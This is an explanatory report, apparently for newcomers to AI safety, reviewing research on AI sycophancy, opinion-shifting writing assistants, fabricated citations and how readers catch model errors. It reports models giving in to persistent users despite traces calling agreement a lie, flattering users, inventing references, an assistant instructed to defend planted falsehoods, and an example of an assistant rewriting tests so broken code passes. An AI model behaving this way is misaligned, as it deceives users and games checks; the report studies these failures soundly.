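| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which the model didn't give the correct fact at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, including its own, though a human who checked 100 turns agreed with 88 per cent of its verdicts. Tang and colleagues suspect that models resist stereotypes better than false facts because developers train them to refuse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to hold on to a correct fact when someone keeps disputing it.

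Many of these models still had the right answer when they gave in. Some produce a reasoning trace, which is working text written before the reply. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then gave in at turn 12. In its trace, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. The trace still contained the correct fact in 83 per cent of the cases where DeepSeek and Gemini gave in on false facts, and in half of Claude's. Emotional appeals were the most effective way to pressure the models. The model's position weakened in 44.3 per cent of the turns that used one, compared with 20 per cent of those that used a faulty logical argument.

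Many newcomers return to the same assistant for weeks while they work on a piece, though few will argue with it about traffic lights for 25 turns, as the simulated user did, and most people are less stubborn. Researchers at MIT and Penn State University collected two weeks of everyday conversations from 38 people and gave them to five models as background. Four of the five became more agreeable, according to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. A condensed profile of the user, like those assistants now store in memory, had the largest effect. Some models became more agreeable even when the background was random text unrelated to the user.

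Asking the model to disregard earlier claims may not help much. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven small, older models on two sets of questions. Simulated users pressed a wrong answer, then withdrew it or told the model to ignore it. Either approach restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the earlier conversation restored it in all 14. Adding trustworthy evidence without deleting the conversation raised accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 per cent. A newcomer who has spent an hour defending a thesis should therefore open a new chat before asking whether it is any good, or at least paste in the relevant paper.

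### How the wording of a claim changes the answer

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions, each with a suggested answer worded in 21 ways. Every model did better when the suggestion was right and worse when it was wrong.

The wording with the largest effect presented the opinion as one held by both the user and the model: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording cut average accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent. Seo and colleagues caution that it may lead a model to continue a scene in which it already holds the opinion. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 percentage points. A user who was "not very sure" had the least influence, and attributing the answer to ChatGPT had less effect than attributing it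 to other outside sources.

Accuracy barely changed when users called themselves experts or begged the model not to let them down. A model may therefore defer to a self-described newcomer who writes "I think" nearly as much as to a professor. Larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions but no better at correcting their own errors when the user suggested another wrong answer.

### Why newcomers are easier to flatter

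A model's agreement is useful only if the model would have disagreed with a worse argument. Suppose half of a newcomer's arguments are sound, and the model endorses 90 per cent of the sound ones and 60 per cent of the unsound ones. An endorsement then raises the chance that an argument is sound only from 50 to 60 per cent. Unlike a specialist, the newcomer has little else to go on, and the endorsement reads the same whether or not the argument is sound.

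Knowing about flattery isn't enough to resist it. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people playing a guessing game. Players who knew beforehand that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played still rated their performance higher than people who got neutral feedback. In a more recent study, people who knew more about AI were more confident about the test questions they had solved with ChatGPT, but judged their performance less accurately.

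Mills wrote the 2025 LessWrong post *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* for people whose assistant seemed to have become conscious or to have helped them reach a profound new theory, often of AI alignment. Mills argued that when users appear to see themselves as serious researchers, the assistant acts like the helper in a film about their success, and its enthusiasm has nothing to do with the quality of their ideas. Mills warned that models would call anything more coherent than "a 3/10" good. This was one editor's impression of mid-2025 models, and Mills still recommended them for learning facts.

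eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, lists warning signs. The discussion has run past eight turns or the assistant's memory is on, the user has never published peer-reviewed work in the field, and the assistant may have said that the user's doubts show the theory is valid. The post's first test takes a few minutes. The user opens a different leading model with memory off and decides in advance how much weight to give its answer. They then attach the work and ask for a critical analysis, using a prompt that doesn't reveal whose work it is. They should not take a bad verdict back to the first assistant, which will probably persuade them that the verdict is wrong.

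One commenter thought the post's later advice, to run an experiment with predictions registered in advance, set an unrealistic standard for what counts as science. The commenter preferred to ask whether people know the state of the art in the field they claim to have advanced. That is also a better question for a newcomer writing an explainer, though they can't yet answer it well. Most newcomers never claim a breakthrough and are more likely to have written an ordinary bad paragraph that an assistant called insightful.

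### When the writer adopts the model's opinion

Sycophancy makes a model more likely to agree with the writer. Writing with a model can also shift the writer's views towards those in its output, which may matter more to newcomers who haven't made up their minds.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some received text suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), these people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably temporary and no greater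 than the effect of ordinary advertising.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), a larger study, followed in *Science Advances*. Its two experiments involved 2,582 people and covered subjects such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes moved even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Requarth notes that neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards made a difference.

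*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then elaborated on what they had read. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Requarth similarly distinguishes rejecting a bad suggestion from noticing that one's sense of the problem has changed. If a model drafts an opening about what AI systems "want", a newcomer might delete it and still organise the explainer around that idea.

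The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, whereas ChatGPT wasn't designed to persuade people of one side of the dispute about reward. An ordinary assistant's default account can still favour one side, especially one that is common in its training text. The experiments also used public controversies, on which many people already had opinions, so they don't show how much someone with three weeks' reading would change their mind. Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, writes down personal thoughts before using such tools, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. This habit is consistent with the *Reactive Writers* findings and takes little effort, though these experiments didn't test it.

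### Asking a model to find fault

Models do find real faults when people ask for them. One commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy had asked a model what a "prosaic" alignment researcher, who tries to make systems built with today's methods safe, might think of a draft post. "The post is now much better and remains unpublished," wrote the commenter, who planned to ask for such criticism much more often and suggested that LessWrong give new authors a standard prompt for it. Nobody else can judge the improvement because the draft was never published, but mere praise from the model probably wouldn't have persuaded the commenter to hold it back.

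The request named a kind of reader, which gave the model something specific to draw on, and didn't call for harshness. Mills is sceptical of prompts such as "brutally honest", because a critic that attacks everything is no more useful than one that praises everything. In the invented example above, the assistant objects to only 10 per cent of sound arguments and 40 per cent of unsound ones, so when it objects unprompted, there is an 80 per cent chance that the argument is unsound. If the newcomer demands criticism and the assistant objects to everything, that chance stays at 50 per cent.

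But an objection has content, and a verdict often has very little. "This is insightful" gives a newcomer nothing to look up, while "this assumes that the system was still receiving reward" does. Mills planned to run *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* itself past several models, expecting mostly flattery and made-up criticisms but hoping for a few genuine typos and lazy inferences. An author can use a list like that if they are able to sort it, which is the hard part for a newcomer. (Using a second model to check facts raises separate problems.)

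Pushing back on a model's own work can help as well. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic answers with full working, some of which contained a planted error, and then disputed them. The model corrected faulty working in 57 per cent of replies to one kind of challenge and 38 per cent of replies to another, and abandoned correct working in only 6 and 4 per cent. However, it corrected wrong answers less often when they came with faulty working than when they came with none. An assistant that has written out a plausible but wrong explanation of reward hacking may be similarly slow to withdraw it.

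### One weak argument, presented three ways

Suppose the newcomer's explainer is about an assistant that rewrote a program's tests so that broken code would pass. Training had rewarded the assistant for passing tests, so the newcomer concludes that it rewrote them because it wants reward. This doesn't follow, because training could have left the assistant with only a habit of making tests pass, which is roughly Turner's point.

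If the newcomer writes "I'm sure this is right. What do you think?", the studies suggest that the model will agree too readily. Seo and colleagues found that confident opinions influenced models more than hesitant ones, and that models were most likely to adopt wrong opinions on hard questions. Writing "our argument" instead of "my argument" would probably make the model agree even more readily. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a model that does object may drop its objection if the newcomer keeps arguing.

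None of these studies tested the effect of calling the argument a rival's. Seo and colleagues found that models still gave weight to wrong answers from a friend, an expert or an article, so attributing the claim to someone else doesn't make a model neutral. Calling the argument a rival's also shows that the newcomer hopes it fails. A model that adapts to its user will probably supply more objections, perhaps including Turner's, but it might object just as strongly to a sound argument.

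A neutral request would be "Assess this argument", with no hint of who wrote it. This resembles eggsyntax's test and the plain questions that Seo and colleagues used as a baseline. Models did better on those plain questions than when a user suggested a wrong answer. Neutral wording removes the influence of the newcomer's opinion, but the model can still make its own mistakes. If it tends to say by default that trained systems want reward, it may approve the argument without any flattery. All three predictions are extrapolations, since Seo and colleagues tested short factual answers, not assessments of arguments.

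The newcomer could try all three versions in separate chats with memory off. If the verdict changes with the supposed author, it is a poor guide to the argument's quality. An objection that appears in all three is less likely to be a response to the framing, though it could still be wrong. If that objection is Turner's, the newcomer can search for the idea and find the essay.

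## How often current models get facts and sources wrong

Wording a question neutrally keeps a newcomer's hopes from influencing the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. No single figure describes how often, because the rate depends on the kind of error, the model and whether it could search the web. Many of the figures people quote also come from models that few still use.

### Five kinds of error

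It helps to sort errors by what a newcomer would have to do to find them.

| Kind of error | An example from the reward-hacking explainer | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The study of warehouse robots | Searching for the title |
| Real reference with wrong details | The paper by Skalse and colleagues, with the wrong year | Comparing it with the paper's first page |
| Unsupported citation | The same paper, cited for the claim that imperfect rewards always make a system worse | Reading the paper carefully |
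| Overstated summary | "Robots learn to cheat", based on one robot arm | Reading the paper and judging how far its result extends |
| Plain false claim | "DeepMind rewarded the arm for speed" | Finding a reliable account |

These kinds of error overlap, since an overstated summary with a citation is also an unsupported citation. Neither the table nor error counts include omissions, such as the missing objection from Alex Turner.

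Older models often fabricated references when they had to work from memory. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tested Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two open models on 144 claims without web search, then looked up the references in two large catalogues. In the best case, they could confirm only 47.5 per cent of the references as real, though some of the rest may be real papers that the catalogues lack. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) found that the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate citations, but some other recent models still do.

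Specialised search tools have almost eliminated fabricated references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit and found almost none that were fabricated. These tools retrieve real papers first, and ordinary code, not the model, verifies each citation. The remaining errors were either small slips copied from the underlying catalogue or real papers cited for claims they don't support.

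General-purpose models still often get the details of references wrong, even when they can search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and asked them for references to 931 papers. The references had to be in BibTeX, a format that bibliography software reads. They scored nine fields in each entry and found errors throughout. Some of the papers were famous, some were little cited and some were too recent for the models to have learned about, which helps to separate what a model remembers from what it looks up. The scoring allowed for papers that exist in several versions, so a model didn't lose marks for giving a preprint's year instead of a journal's. A wrong year in an explainer does little harm, but a wrong title or author can stop a reader from finding the paper.

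The evidence on unsupported citations is less exact because someone has to read the source to check a citation. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports a study in which even the most advanced models frequently cited the wrong medical papers. Momeni and Hoeber's students had to correct baseless claims even in summaries of sources they had saved themselves. Having the right document therefore doesn't prevent unsupported claims, at least with a model as weak as GPT-4o mini.

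Overstated summaries are even harder to count, because a marker has to decide how strong the evidence was before judging whether a summary exaggerates it. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a benchmark in which an agent has to find studies on the open web, discard the poor ones, weigh conflicting results and keep the uncertainty in its conclusion. A model could do the first three well and still overstate its conclusion by leaving out a word such as "may".

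In Tang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and the other models missed 2 to 8 per cent of general-knowledge questions before the simulated user began to argue. That range is a rough starting estimate of how often models make plain false claims. A newcomer asking about a small, contentious field should probably expect a higher rate.

### How quickly known failures fade

Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, studied how long published findings about language models remain true. They chose 50 widely cited findings, on topics from arithmetic to cultural bias, and repeated the tests on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to estimate how much of the original effect remained by September 2026.

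In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models as a case study. Stephen Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, says the leading models fabricated references at a rate at or near zero.

Of the 50 findings, 22 had "expired", 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. A finding counts as expired when a fifth or less of its original effect is left, even if the effect is still strong in some models. If the effect in the Walters and Wilder study is simply the share of fabricated citations, that finding would expire once the trend fell to 11 per cent. An assistant that invented about one reference in ten would still be a problem for a newcomer.

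The findings that faded were mostly about failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long document. Two findings that only weakened matter more to newcomers. Models still invent the names of software packages and hallucinate in niche domains, though less than they did.

Queen and Zou found that only one kind of sycophancy had grown, praise that follows the user's stated preference, though some accounts of the study concluded that sycophancy had grown in general. They classed six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception as expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that most leading models eventually gave in to a user who kept arguing. Both can be right if newer models withstand the challenges in the original tests but still give way after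 ten or twenty turns. A newcomer can therefore worry a little less that one sceptical question will make an assistant abandon a correct answer, but should be just as suspicious of its compliments.

The 50 findings may well make progress look faster than it has been on ordinary, obscure mistakes. Developers read widely cited papers too, and a famous failure is an obvious thing to fix, while failures that nobody has written about don't get that attention.

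### What reached print

If models have nearly stopped inventing references, the scientific literature doesn't show it yet. Two large audits published in 2026 found steep rises.

The larger study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Preprints are papers that authors post before peer review.

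A model didn't necessarily invent a reference that nobody can find. The reference may be to a newspaper, or software may have misread the title. People also made up references, or garbled them beyond recognition, long before chatbots. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one nonexistent education paper to articles apparently published in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

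Zhao, Wang and colleagues dealt with this by never trying to decide which individual references were fabricated. They proceeded as follows.

1. They searched for each title in two large catalogues, which matched 95.1 per cent of references.
2. They used GPT-4o mini to set aside items that weren't academic works and to repair badly extracted titles. That left 1.54 per cent unmatched.
3. They looked for those in Google Scholar.
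4. They measured how the share that was still unmatched changed over time.

The share was fairly steady until late 2022, at a level that represents ordinary error. The researchers attribute the rise above that level to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

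The method can't rule out other causes of the increase, such as growth in "paper mills", businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. But the excess was higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of model-written prose, and in individual papers with more such signs, as one would expect if models were the main cause.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the second audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. They judged references one at a time in about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team looked up each reference's identifier, a permanent code for a paper, and checked whether it led to the paper named in the reference. If it didn't, the team searched four databases for the named title. They counted the reference as an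 ordinary error if the title appeared under another identifier, and as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases.

The system flagged 4,046 references as fabricated in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The system's precision was 91 per cent, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged was probably real.

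The audits all show the rise becoming steep in mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' rate for August 2025 implies roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, since papers in their PubMed Central sample averaged about 51 references each. Topaz's group found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, about a twenty-seventh as many.

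The Topaz group's exclusions probably explain most of the gap. The group could check only references with a working identifier, which excluded 23 per cent of the total. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it enters their count only if a person or a publisher's software attached a real paper's identifier to it. A commenter under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) made this point, and had found a materials science article with at least nine apparently invented references that the audit could not have caught. The larger estimate is therefore probably closer to the true number of invented references, while the smaller one is better evidence about particular papers.

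In the *Lancet* audit, 91 per cent of the papers with fabricated references had only one or two. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who hadn't verified a tool's output. One surgical paper, however, had 18 fabricated references out of 30. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also found many papers with a few fabrications and very few in which most references were fabricated.

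They also counted the earlier publications of each paper's last author, usually the most senior member of a team. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62 per cent fewer papers than comparable authors, and on SSRN 73 per cent fewer. About half of these authors on SSRN had published nothing before 2023. The rate of hallucinated references also fell sharply as team size increased.

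Inexperienced authors may use models more, or may be worse at noticing that a reference doesn't belong, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations. Either would apply to someone three weeks into AI safety who writes alone. Publication counts miss some newcomers, though, because a professor with 200 papers counts as experienced even in an unfamiliar subject.

### Why the count can rise while models improve

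The number of fabricated references in print depends on more than the quality of the models:

fabricated references in print = references taken from models × share that are fabricated × share of those that nobody removes

Suppose that authors take a million references from models in one year, that 20 per cent are fabricated, and that authors catch 95 per cent of the fabrications before publication. The remaining 10,000 reach print. Two years later, the models fabricate only 2 per cent of references, but authors take 20 million from them and catch the same share of fabrications. Now 20,000 reach print, even though the fabrication rate is a tenth of what it was.

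Something like this seems to have happened. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the steep rise came roughly 18 months after ChatGPT's release because assistants had by then gained web search and research tools that produce citations automatically. The third term may have grown too, because an author who has checked thirty references and found them all real has little reason to check the next one.

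The audits also don't cover the models that performed so well at Stanford. One stops in August 2025 and the other in February 2026, and biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Researchers whose papers came out in early 2026 were mostly using assistants from 2025 or earlier, and many will have used free or outdated ones. Fabrication in new papers may have begun to fall since then, but, as Topaz said, the existing contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

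Old fabricated references can also mislead careful people. When several papers cite a nonexistent work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. Their own method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so their count may have missed widely copied fabrications. A Google Scholar entry for the warehouse-robot study therefore doesn't prove that the study exists. A newcomer needs to find the paper itself, or at least an abstract on a publisher's site.

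### The age of the evidence

Research on language models takes so long to appear that much of it describes products people have stopped using. For *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared or tested language models, and counted the days from the release of the newest model each one tested to its publication. The median was 474 days over the whole period and 531 in 2026. With a lag of 474 days, the newest model in a study published in early December 2026 would date from August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.

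Among the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the tested model, 97 per cent came out after the successor's release. Slow peer review is only part of the reason, because four in five of the journal articles published after a successor's release had also reached the journal after it. The models tested in preprints were about 109 days younger than those in journal articles, even when Gabashvili counted the age of the articles' models at submission rather than publication.

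Gabashvili stresses that a newer model doesn't make an older result wrong. Problems arise when authors or readers apply the older result to "AI" in general. Stephen Turner cites an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The researchers had tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged the limitation in their discussion. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a study of whether AI therapy breaches ethical standards relied on models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

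Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the tests that were run on it, which makes it harder to check whether old results still hold. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines this problem in 5,242 papers that named specific models in their abstracts.

Most published error rates are therefore probably too high for today's assistants, at least for errors caused by limited capability, though they may be about right for a free model that is two years old. Before relying on any figure, a newcomer can check the methods section for which model was tested and whether it could search. A claim that "chatbots invent half their references" might be true of GPT-3.5 in 2023 but not of any model still on sale.

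### Where models are very accurate

Models now make hardly any mistakes on some difficult work. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested them on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under three dollars each. The problems were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the solutions. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

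How hard a question is for a person is a poor guide to how likely a model is to get it wrong. A model that can do research-level physics may still get a publication year wrong. A calculation contains what is needed to work out the answer, and its steps have to agree with one another. A publication year can't be worked out, so the model must have learned it or look it up.

The physics problems were also well defined, each with a single correct answer that someone could mark. They were parts of research projects, not whole ones. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which evaluates agents on physics research from start to finish, gives a rough sense of the difference in scale. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, averaged 194 tool uses, an hour and three-quarters of work and a cost of about $27.

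Few parts of an explainer resemble a physics calculation. A newcomer could reasonably trust a current model to determine whether a particular proxy is hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues. But a model can't derive whether specialists consider Turner's objection important, because that depends on their opinions.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to see

Fabricated references are the easiest errors to count, because a paper either exists or doesn't. They are also the easiest for newcomers to catch. As models fabricate fewer references, the remaining errors are therefore harder for newcomers to catch on average.

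Suppose, using invented figures, that an older assistant supplies 100 references, of which 30 are fabricated and 10 are real but don't support the claim. A newcomer who searches for every title will find 30 of the 40 errors. If a newer assistant supplies 100 references with 1 fabrication and 6 unsupported citations, the same search will find only 1 of the 7 errors. The newcomer is much better off, with 6 undetected errors instead of 10, but may take a search that turns up no fabrications as proof that the references are sound. Tay's results with academic search tools follow this pattern, with hardly any fabrications but some unsupported citations.

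Researchers who study fabricated references think they are a smaller problem than other citation errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues call unsupported citations more prevalent and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, described the *Lancet* audit as "low-hanging fruit" and told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations matter more. Nobody has measured these other errors across the literature on a comparable scale, so the claim that they are more common rests on smaller studies and experience.

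Automated checkers also miss misrepresented sources more often than invented ones. CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested models on legal citations, some of them faulty. An agent running on GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, caught every nonexistent case and 97.1 per cent of wrong case names, but only 84 per cent of citations that misrepresented what a case had decided, which take reading to find.

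Fabricated references that survive are not easy to spot by eye. Those in the *Lancet* audit matched the narrow topics of the papers that cited them, followed the correct format and named real researchers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that fabricated references crediting a real scientist tended to credit a prominent one. A newcomer who has just learned the leading names in a field may find an invented paper more convincing because it carries one of them.

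## How well non-experts spot errors in fluent text

Studies vary widely in how often people reject a language model's wrong answers. In one experiment people rejected about one wrong answer in six, and in another they rejected nine in ten. The second group had studied the subject, which probably explains part of the gap, but the questions and errors also differed.

### Hits and false alarms

Measuring how well a reader spots errors requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of false statements the reader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of true statements the reader flags. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a reader who flags every sentence will catch every error without necessarily being able to recognise one.

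Suppose the reward-hacking explainer makes 30 factual claims, 5 of them false, and three people mark the claims they doubt.

| Reader | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts everything | 5 of 5 | 25 of 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 1 of 5 | 5 of 25 | 20% | 20% |
| Knows the field | 4 of 5 | 5 of 25 | 80% | 20% |

The guesser found a false claim, but picking six claims at random would do as well on average. The gap between the two rates is evidence that only the reader who knows the field can tell true claims from false ones.

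Even a good reader's doubts are less often correct when the text contains fewer errors. If a newer model had written the explainer and only 1 of the 30 claims were false, the reader who knows the field would probably still catch the false one, but would also flag about six true ones.

### Hard questions with persuasive answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and an imaginary assistant called Theta supplied one of them. Theta was wrong half the time, but nobody told the participants. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Real AI tools had written the explanations, including persuasive ones for the wrong answers.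 Participants could open the links but could not run their own searches.

With only two possible answers, disagreeing with Theta amounts to flagging its answer as false, so the results convert directly into the two rates.

| What came with Theta's answer | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| An explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| An explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |

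In the first two rows, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This is because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers usually sounded more plausible than the right ones. The low hit rates therefore describe how people handle popular misconceptions, and people would probably do better on ordinary facts. A newcomer to AI safety has to check both ordinary facts, such as the year of a paper, and plausible ideas that may be misconceptions, such as the idea that trained systems want reward, which Turner considers mistaken.

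The differences between the rows are more informative, because each person saw a randomly chosen version of an answer. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also raised people's confidence after a wrong answer by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

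Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, for example, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes it about half. People rejected 30 per cent of the self-contradictory answers and 17 per cent of the other wrong answers that came with explanations. The contradictions helped, then, but 70 per cent of the time people still went along with an answer that its own explanation refuted. (The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.)

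Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found much the same when they planted contradictions. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers by GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement about free speech depends on a certain assumption. In seven of the answers, the researchers put a wrong conclusion under reasoning they had left intact. Participants needed no outside knowledge to notice the error, because the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning above it.

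Friedman and colleagues estimated that the professionals in their study caught 25 per cent of the errors in short answers, 54 per cent in medium ones and 31 per cent in long ones. The false alarm rates were 29, 19 and 21 per cent, so on short answers people did no better than guessing. Friedman and colleagues see a possible advantage in medium-length answers, but the study had only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so one unusually easy question could have produced the pattern. The small sample is less likely to explain why people missed so many errors overall.

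### Working with an assistant that misleads

People usually encounter a model's errors while they are trying to get something done, and may not be looking for them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues recruited 77 people from two universities to do three kinds of task with an assistant based on GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 objects by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The assistant had hidden instructions to include plausible falsehoods and defend them if anyone objected.

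Some of the falsehoods were subtle. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, but the assistant wrote "cells". Others should have been easier to catch. The assistant ranked a box of matches third among the objects for the moon, where there is no air for a match to burn in, while the experts ranked it last.

On the survival rankings, people did worse with the assistant than without it, so they must have given up some judgments they would have got right alone. For the other two tasks, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the 11 planted errors in the summary and the 20 in the travel advice remained in people's final work. They didn't count how many true statements people threw out, so the experiment yields no false alarm rate. They also report the scores as a spread, from people who kept few errors to people who kept many, and give no average hit rate.

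The most useful results come from recordings of people's clicks, scrolling and typing. When planning the trip, people who kept many errors tended to copy or paste five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. Those who kept few errors copied or pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the summary task, some of the people who kept few errors began by reading the article closely, but none of those who kept many did. People who cared more about the task may have both pasted less and read more carefully, so these results don't prove that pasting less would have made anyone more accurate.

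A few people noticed that something was wrong, paused and typed a challenge such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but eventually adopted the assistant's ranking. One participant wrote that, after they discussed the disagreement, "it convinced me". Ordinary assistants are not instructed to defend falsehoods, and in the tests by Tang and colleagues they often gave in to a persistent user. But a newcomer who takes a doubt back to the same assistant learns little, whether it defends its answer or gives in.

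### Judges who had time to investigate

People might catch more errors if they had more than fifteen minutes and could look into each answer properly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 UK freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without help from AI. Half also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written for each question.

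GPT-4 answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Participants who received its suggestions got 73 per cent right, and those who did not got 74 per cent. After hours of research, the assisted group did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion, because they abandoned about as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

The participants had some ability to tell when GPT-4 was wrong, since they moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones. But their confidence in the wrong answers went up after the research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant reported finding "no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer", although Option B was correct.

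But confidence can rise without bias. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-4 has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and that a search turns up something that contradicts it 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong and 5 per cent of the time when it is right. A search that finds no contradiction should then raise a careful person's confidence from 75 to 80 per cent. That person will sometimes be wrong despite reasoning well, because the search is weak. Bias would make the rise larger than the search justified, but we can't tell the two explanations apart from the average rise alone. Either way, for someone writing an explainer, an hour of reading that turns up no objection feels more conclusive than it is.

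### What knowing the subject adds

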